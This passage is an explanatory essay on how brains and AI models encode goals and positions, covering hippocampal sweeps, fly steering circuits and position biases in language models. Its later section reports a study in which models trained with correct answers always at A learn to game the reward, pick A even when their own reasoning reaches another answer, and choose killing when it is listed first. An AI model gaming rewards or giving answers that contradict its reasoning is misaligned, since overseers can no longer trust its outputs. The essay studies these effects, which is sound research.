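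Yu and colleagues decoded 137,651 sweeps. The sweeps' directions were most concentrated around the direction of the goal, less so around that of the rat's movement and least around that of its head. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run backwards relative to its movement. Sweeps were also longer when the goal was farther away, so they may indicate distance as well as direction. After the goal moved, sweeps pointed more towards its new location than its old one.

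Yu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a sweep's direction and the rat's later movements while it waited to choose a platform. This counts against the idea that sweeps merely rehearse the next step. The sweeps pointed more consistently towards the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones, even after the researchers allowed for the rat's distance from the goal. This link with behaviour is less certain, because the comparison covered only five animals and the p-value was not far below the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.03 in a one-sided test). It is also only a correlation, since nobody altered the sweeps to see whether the rats then chose differently.

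The honeycomb maze does not fully separate the goal's direction from the route to it, because the correct platform is always the one closer to the goal. A cell that represents how good each direction is as a next step would therefore also favour the goal's direction. A maze with a detour would separate the two, like the small room described earlier, where the mouse has to go down before it can reach the cheese above it. The sweeps should point through the wall if they represent the goal, and along the detour if they represent the route.

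### Cells that follow a reward

Other hippocampal cells fire near a reward wherever it is. In *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, Gauthier and Tank (2018) trained mice to run along a virtual corridor whose walls looked different at every point. The mice received water 366 cm along the track in some blocks of runs and 166 cm along in others. This is the same manipulation as moving the coin or the cheese. When the water moves, a cell that encodes a place should keep firing beside the same stretch of wall, while a cell that encodes the reward should fire near the water's new location.

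The researchers recorded 19,618 cells in six mice by imaging a protein that glows when a cell is active. Of these, 3,842 fired in a particular part of the track with each reward position. Most of this group kept firing in the same place or switched to an apparently random one when the reward moved. But about 160 cells, 4.2% of this group and 0.8% of all the cells recorded, fired near the reward in both positions. About a third of these reward cells fired before the water arrived at either position, so the water could not have triggered them.

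Reward cells use a reference frame attached to the reward. Unlike the maze network's cheese channels, a reward cell becomes active only when the animal is near the reward. Its activity could therefore help the animal recognise that it has arrived, but would not indicate the reward's direction from far away.

Gauthier and Tank then switched other mice between two different tracks. Most place cells fired at unrelated positions on the two tracks, as they usually do when an animal changes environments, but the cells that fired near the reward on one track also fired near it on the other. In their statistical model, these cells accounted for the entire surplus of cells near the reward. They concluded that the hippocampus has a population of cells dedicated to reward.

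*A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo, 2025) complicates that conclusion. Mice again looked for hidden rewards that moved. Some cells kept firing at the same position relative to the reward, but together their activity spanned the whole task, not just the moments around the reward. More cells joined this group as the mice learned.

The encoding may also differ between parts of the hippocampus. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* studied mice that learned several reward locations over multiple days. In the dorsal part of CA1, more place cells were active as the mice approached a reward, but the set of active cells changed with the reward's location. In the intermediate part, the same cells were active as the mice approached several of the locations. Both parts could therefore indicate that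 a reward is near, the dorsal part by how many cells are active and the intermediate part by which ones are.

### Heading cells and goal cells in the fly

Researchers have traced in detail how the fruit fly's brain turns a goal into a movement, which the hippocampal recordings do not show. In these experiments, a fly is held in place on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen that shows a bright vertical bar. The bar moves as the fly turns, so it acts like a distant landmark such as the sun. Flies often adopt a directional goal, choosing an arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keeping to it for hundreds of body lengths.

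*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines two groups of cells during this behaviour. Each group forms an array in which activity peaks at one position, and that position represents an angle. The peak in the EPG cells follows the fly's heading. The researchers suspected that the peak in the FC2 cells represents the direction the fly wants to go.

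These two angles are the same while the fly walks straight towards its goal. To separate them, the researchers made the bar jump by 90 degrees, as if something had suddenly turned the fly. On average, the EPG peak moved by about 90 degrees and the FC2 peak stayed where it was. The fly then turned back to its old course. If the FC2 cells had encoded the goal's direction relative to the fly's body, their peak would have moved too, so their frame is allocentric. This analysis used only the 7% of jumps that met strict conditions, including that the fly clearly returned to its old heading. The results were much the same with looser conditions, which 59% of the jumps met.

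Mussells Pires and colleagues then used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two positions about 173 degrees apart in the array. The directions in which the flies settled differed by 166 degrees on average. This is strong evidence that the cells influence the fly's goal, and it resembles retargeting the maze agent through channel 55. The same position in the array produced different directions in different flies, as expected, because the offset between the EPG cells and the bar differs from fly to fly.

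### Converting a compass direction into a turn

To steer, the fly has to convert the two compass directions into a left or right turn. It does this with 24 cells called PFL3, of which 12 send their output to the left side of the brain and 12 to the right. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) had already used a map of the connections between cells to predict that PFL3 cells turn the fly towards a goal.

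Each PFL3 cell adds an input for the fly's heading to an input for its goal. The goal input is the same for the left and right cells, but their heading inputs are shifted in opposite directions. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, put the shift at 67.5 degrees. Let *θ* be the fly's heading and *g* its goal, both measured clockwise from north, and let *h* be a cell's position in the array, from 0 to 360 degrees. With the inputs equally strong and the fly's personal compass offset left out, their model is

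right cell at *h* = *f*(cos(*θ* + 67.5° − *h*) + cos(*g* − *h*))

left cell at *h* = *f*(cos(*θ* − 67.5° − *h*) + cos(*g* − *h*))

Here *f* converts a cell's total input into a firing rate. The fly turns toward the side whose cells fire more in total.

Suppose the fly faces 30° and its goal is at 90°, so it needs to turn 60 degrees to the right. The heading input to the right cells peaks at 30° + 67.5° = 97.5°, only 7.5 degrees from the goal input's peak at 90°. The two waves nearly coincide and reinforce each other. In the left cells, the heading input peaks at 30° − 67.5° = −37.5°, which is 127.5 degrees from the goal, so the waves largely cancel. Two cosine waves of height 1 whose peaks are an angle *δ* apart add up to a wave of height 2 × cos(*δ*/2), which gives

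right: 2 × cos(3.75°) = 2.00

left: 2 × cos(63.75°) = 0.88

The function *f* has to be nonlinear for this difference to have an effect. If firing rates were proportional to input, both totals would be zero, because each wave has as much below zero as above it. In the simplest case, *f* sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The total firing is then proportional to the height of the wave, so the right cells fire more than twice as much as the left ones and the fly turns right.

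The table shows the same calculation for other headings, with the goal still at 90°. The last column is for a third group of cells, PFL2, whose heading input is shifted by 180°.

| Heading | Right cells | Left cells | Turn | PFL2 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.00 | 0.88 | Right | 1.00 |
| 90° (at the goal) | 1.66 | 1.66 | None | 0.00 |
| 150° | 0.88 | 2.00 | Left | 1.00 |
| 270° (opposite the goal) | 1.11 | 1.11 | None | 2.00 |

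Adding 40 degrees to both the heading and the goal direction would not change any number in the table. The output depends only on the angle between them, so the circuit has converted two allocentric directions into an egocentric one.

Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted a similar model to recordings from individual cells. It gives the goal input a weight of 0.63 and uses a smooth function in place of the sharp cut-off:

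*f*(*x*) = 29.23 × ln(1 + e^(2.17 × (*x* − 0.7))) spikes per second

Take a pair of cells that both prefer a goal at 105°, where the right cell prefers a heading of 22.5° and the left cell a heading of 157.5°. For the fly that faces 30° with its goal at 90°, the inputs are

right: cos(7.5°) + 0.63 × cos(15°) = 1.60

left: cos(127.5°) + 0.63 × cos(15°) = 0.00

and the firing rates are about 61 and 6 spikes per second. Repeating this for all 24 cells with their published preferred angles gives totals of about 224 spikes per second on the right and 109 on the left, so this version also predicts a right turn.

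### Tests of the steering circuit

Mussells Pires and colleagues found that PFL3 cells on one side of a fly's brain became more active about a tenth of a second before the fly turned to that side. Activating PFL3 cells on one side with a laser turned the fly that way on 92% of trials. Activating a similar cell type with different connections did not have this effect.

The researchers also silenced about 10 of the 24 cells. A fly can still hold many directions with the remaining cells, so they tested six. A stream of air came from each direction in turn, and after it stopped the flies had to keep facing the way it had come from. Flies with silenced cells held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions on average, depending on the experiment. This effect is small, but about as large as the model predicts when that many cells are silenced.

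In the same task, flies with silenced EPG cells could still turn into the wind while it blew, but they could not return to its direction after it stopped. An egocentric rule such as "turn towards the side the wind comes from" is enough while the fly can feel the wind. Once the wind has stopped, the fly needs to remember its direction and sense its own heading in the same reference frame.

In the table, the steering cells' left and right totals are equal when the fly faces directly away from its goal, as they are when it faces the goal, so with these cells alone the fly might fail to turn round. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turned at least as fast after the bar jumped by 180 degrees as after it jumped by 90. The PFL2 cells probably explain this, since they are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. They don't specify which way to turn, but they amplify any small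 difference between left and right. When the researchers activated them artificially, flies turned in unpredictable directions and stepped backwards. The cells are quiet when the fly is nearly facing its goal, which helps to prevent it from turning too far.

A fly's turns depend on more than this goal. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) reports that a cell called DNa02, which carries steering commands out of the brain, receives input directly from PFL3 cells and also responds to smells and temperature. A fly might therefore leave its course because of a smell while its FC2 cells still represent the old direction, and anyone who inferred its goal from its path alone would then be wrong.

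It is also unclear where the fly stores its goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 peak drift while the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged. They suggest that the FC2 cells may only pass the goal on to the steering cells, while the memory is stored in the strengths of connections between cells. Similarly, the maze network's attraction to the corner may be stored in its weights.

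The experiments tested only which way a fly walks, not how far. Mussells Pires and colleagues speculate that the same circuit also steers insects towards particular places. Another part of the brain would then have to calculate the direction from the insect to the place and update the goal angle as the insect moves. For example, if the place is 4 metres east and 3 metres north of the insect, the goal angle starts at about 53° east of north. After the insect has walked 3 metres due east, the angle has to be about 18°. The steering cells could work exactly as before, because the only information they need about the place is the current goal angle.

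## Position shortcuts in language models

A position in a sequence of words is the textual analogue of a place, and it also needs a reference frame. In the sentence "The box holds a coin, the bag holds a key and the jar holds a ring", the word "key" has a position in each of three reference frames. Its absolute index, counted from the start of the text, is 10. Its offset from the word the model is currently processing is 6 words back when that word is "ring". Its order in the list of items is second. The table shows how each changes when the sentence is edited.

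| Edit | Absolute index | Offset from the last word | Order in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 back | Second |
| "Look carefully:" added in front | 12 | 6 back | Second |
| "a ring" becomes "a gold ring" | 10 | 7 back | Second |
| "The cup holds a pin," added in front | 15 | 6 back | Third |

An absolute index resembles a position on a map, and an offset resembles an egocentric position. Order in a list is defined in a frame attached to the list, much as "beside the bed" is defined in a frame attached to the bed.

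### How a transformer registers position

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words). In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token with information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that match it well. If matching depended only on content, word order would make no difference. BERT, an early transformer, therefore adds a learned vector for each token's absolute index, its position in the sequence. XLNet encodes the offsets between tokens. Many current models rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their index. For tokens at indices *m* and *n*, the rotations differ by (*m* − *n*) times a fixed angle, so the match depends on the offset.

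In models that generate text, each token can attend only to earlier ones, which gives the model another clue to order. But none of this directly gives a word's position in a list, so the model has to work that out from the text.

### Answers in the first sentence

An older experiment on question answering is the closest parallel to a coin that always lies at the end of the level. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained models to mark where in a passage the answer to a question starts and ends. Of the 87,599 training questions in a standard dataset, they kept only the 28,263 whose answer was in the first sentence. About a third of the test questions had their answer in the first sentence. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

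| Model | Trained on a random sample of the same size | Trained on first-sentence answers |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (not a transformer) | 70.5 | 27.9 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 |

The BERT model trained on first-sentence answers scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was elsewhere. It failed in the same way as the CoinRun agent, in that it kept its ability to find the right words within a sentence but applied it to the wrong sentence.

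XLNet uses relative position encodings but scored only 16.8 on questions whose answers were outside the first sentence, so relative encodings do not prevent the shortcut. The start of the passage can serve as a landmark, as the end wall does in CoinRun. Giving BERT's input words random but increasing position indices raised its score on answers in later sentences to 34.6. The score may have stayed low because the first sentence still came first. Shuffling the sentences in the training passages, the equivalent of moving the cheese, raised BERT's overall score to 81.9, but it garbles passages whose sentences depend on one another.

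The best remedy left the passages unchanged. During training, Ko and colleagues combined the model's probability *p*ᵢ that the answer starts at word *i* with a bias term *b*ᵢ that favours the positions where training answers lie:

combined probability = softmax(log *p*ᵢ + *g* × log *b*ᵢ)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and *g* is a weight that the network computes for each example. Because the bias term already favours the first sentence, the model gains little by learning to favour it too. When the researchers dropped the bias term for testing, BERT's score on the later sentences rose to 79.8. With *g* fixed at 1, the score reached only 18.7, and the learned weight averaged about 7.4, so a weak correction was not enough. This remedy works only if the designer knows that position is the misleading cue.

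### Letters and slots in multiple-choice tests

Language models also favour certain positions when nobody has deliberately tied those positions to reward. In an early study, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved every correct answer in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to the same letter. LLaMA-30B got 68.2% right when the correct answer was always A, 54.1% for B, 50.1% for C and 41.2% for D.

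*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes how to use such figures to separate the effect of position from that of content. If a model ignores the content of the options and chooses slot *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, its accuracy is also *q*ⱼ when the correct answer is always in slot *j*. The accuracies for the four slots then add up to 1, however strongly the model prefers one slot, so any excess over 1 comes from content.

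For example, suppose a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and otherwise chooses A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Its accuracy for slot *j* is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ⱼ. If *s* is 0.6, the four accuracies are

0.80, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.64

and their sum is 2.80. The sum is always 1 + 3*s*, so an experimenter who sees only the accuracies can work out that *s* = (2.80 − 1) / 3 = 0.6.

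LLaMA-30B's accuracies add up to 2.136, which gives an *s* of about 0.38 and implies that LLaMA-30B chooses A on about 49% of the remaining questions. This simple model fits only roughly. It predicts that LLaMA-30B will choose A 40% of the time when the correct answers are spread evenly, but Zheng and colleagues measured 34.6%. The preference for A probably affects LLaMA-30B's choice most when option A already looks plausible.

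A model that favours option A may be favouring the letter or the first slot. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters and then by removing them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy had a standard deviation across letters of 5.5 points with ordinary labels and 5.1 with shuffled letters. With no letters, the standard deviation across slots was 1.0. The model therefore mostly favoured the letter, which is closer to preferring an object's appearance than a place. Some other models still favoured certain slots without letters. *Gated Against One Model* found that slot mattered more than letter when models tried to answer legal questions without seeing them. The reference frame therefore has to be tested for each model and task.

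In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst slot on MMLU in English, without extended reasoning.

| Model | Answers directly | Sees five examples first | Reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
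| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, and step-by-step reasoning usually reduced them further. With extended reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no gap. The gaps were often larger in other languages, and GPT-5.2's gap rose to 20.8 points in Chinese.

A language model with a small gap may still have a position preference. In the simple model above, the gap is (1 − *s*) × (largest *q* − smallest *q*). If *s* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the preferences stay the same, the gap falls from 16 points to 4 because the language model guesses on fewer questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that could detect position bias only in models with roughly 60% to 95% accuracy.

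Reasoning may also help less when there is no correct answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), reasoning before an economic choice increased the estimated position bias of three small models. In a fourth, it reversed the bias and made it stronger.

### The first or second answer

Developers also use language models as judges that compare two answers to the same question. To test for position bias, an experimenter swaps the order of the answers and asks again. A judge that chooses by content picks the same answer both times, while one that chooses by position picks the same slot.

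A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. To measure position bias, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore took the share of verdicts that changed when the options were swapped and subtracted the share that changed when the same prompt was repeated. For five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100. For two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it was 37 and 21. But all eight of the typed decision models they tested, which return a probability for each option instead of text, had a position bias, and the largest was 24 in 100.

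*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports how far each language-model judge's choices departed from an even split between the first and second slots when every pair appeared in both orders. Across 21 judges, the departure ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was 8.3 for GPT-5.4. This measure can miss position bias, because a judge scores zero if it favours the first slot in some pairs and the second slot in equally many others.

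The bias can be much larger when the answers are hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare closely matched summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

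DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary when the article came after the summaries, but the first when the article came before them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Someone who had tested DeepSeek-V3.1 only with the article last might describe it as preferring the second summary, and would then predict the wrong slot for the other layout. They would predict the right slot for both layouts if they described it as preferring the summary next to the article.

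Position bias also depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong bias towards the second of two summaries, but Norman and colleagues measured a departure of only 4.1 points for the same model on questions to chat assistants.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. The typed decision models' probabilities support this. Lukassen and colleagues report that 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9, although these figures pool position with several other biases. However, the pairs for which Zarei and colleagues' judges chose by position were hardly more alike in wording than the rest. Similar wording is only a rough guide to similar quality, so this doesn't rule out the explanation. Letting judges declare a tie, and having them reflect on each criterion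 first, reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

### How a model retrieves one of several facts

A model can also use position to find the right answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." When asked what Tim loves, a model could do any of the following:

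- find that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieve the drink or food from that pair (a positional mechanism)
- look for the item linked to the name Tim (a lexical mechanism)
- follow a pointer to the word "tea" that an earlier layer has already found (a reflexive mechanism)

All of these mechanisms lead to "tea", so the answer alone is not enough to tell which one the model used. The researchers ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They took the activations at the last token of this prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied them into the run on the original text. Each mechanism would now produce a different answer.

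| Mechanism | Information in the copied activations | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The name Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the researchers had copied the finished answer rather than a pointer. To check, they used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original. Copying from the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", as one would expect if they had copied a pointer, since the original text had no "cod" to point to. Copying from the next layer did produce "cod".

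With 20 groups of words in the list, the positional mechanism almost fully determined Gemma 2 2B's answers for the first and last groups, but only about 20% of its answers for the middle groups. In the middle, the model often chose a group close to the indicated one, so its positional information was still present but approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated. The lexical mechanism was strongest when the answer was the last word in a group. The reflexive mechanism took over when the answer was the first word, because a token's representation can't include information from later words.

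Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the model's preferences by giving each group *i* a score:

score of *i* = positional weight × bell curve centred on the indicated position + lexical weight if *i* is the lexical group + reflexive weight if *i* is the reflexive group

The bell curve was wider for positions in the middle. The predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely (0.50). The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

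These results do not show which frame the positional mechanism uses. In both example texts, the second pair is second in order and starts at about the same absolute index and distance from the question. Adding a different amount of filler before and between the pairs in each text could separate these frames. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler between groups, the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

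This kind of positional retrieval is not a shortcut, because the model works out the position from the name in the question, and the position changes when the name moves. The maze network's cheese channels also use a position to represent where something is. A preference for option A is more like the maze agent's attraction to the corner, because the preferred position stays the same when the right answer moves.

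### Rewarding the letter A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) recreated the fixed-coin setup with language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at A. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average reward more likely. The reward depended on the chosen option and the format, but not on the reasoning. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

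After the biased training, Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 94% of the test questions and got 31% right. Without that training, it chose A on 26% and got 82% right. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely defaulted to A. They may have already solved so many training problems that always choosing A would have earned little extra reward. The Llama result shows that being able to solve the problems does not always prevent a model from learning the shortcut.

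Some models still worked out the right answer but did not choose it. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A. A simple check of the final number found such mismatches in 19% of this model's test answers, while a language-model judge found them in 66%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both methods found far more mismatches than they did after unbiased training.

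The preference for A also spread to other tasks. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after biased training, compared with 27% after unbiased training. The researchers also asked the biased model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it by honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A, but never when it was option B, so it was following the position or the letter rather than the content.

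Another 200 training steps with the correct answers in random positions helped some models more than others. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A. As in Brown and Young's agents, an early preference can persist through later training that no longer rewards it.

The option labelled A was always listed first, so these tests don't show whether the models had learned to choose the label A or the first position. Listing the options in the order D, C, B, A would show which.

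Mishra and colleagues created this cue deliberately, but a similar one could arise by accident. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models writing multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer more often in certain positions. If developers train on such questions without shuffling the options, position will predict reward. But this may not explain the biases in existing models, because Zheng and colleagues found no consistent position preference among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

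Reinforcement learning can also reduce a position bias. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a model that compared pairs of texts and at first favoured the second. As reinforcement learning progressed, it chose the first text closer to 50% of the time.

### Whether a position bias is a goal

In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, choosing A fits the definition of a proxy goal because it earned full marks in training but failed once the correct answers moved.

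The definition fits an ordinary judge less well. Nobody has shown that choosing a particular slot earned these judges extra reward in training, and a judge whose only goal was to choose the second slot would do so even when the first answer was clearly better. A judge that aims for quality but gives one slot a small bonus would behave much like the real ones, and so would a judge that has no goal involving position and only breaks ties in a biased way.

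Even the models trained to choose A provide little evidence of a goal. Choosing A takes a single step, so a goal of choosing A and a habit of writing "A" produce the same behaviour. In this respect, they are more like the CoinRun actor than the maze agents, which reach the corner by different routes.

A menu could distinguish a model with the goal of choosing A from one with only a habit of writing "A". The model would have to move a cursor up or down to an option and then confirm its choice, with the cursor starting in a different place each time. If it has the goal, it should move the cursor to A from any starting point, even if no training example involved a menu, whereas the habit alone would not produce this behavior.
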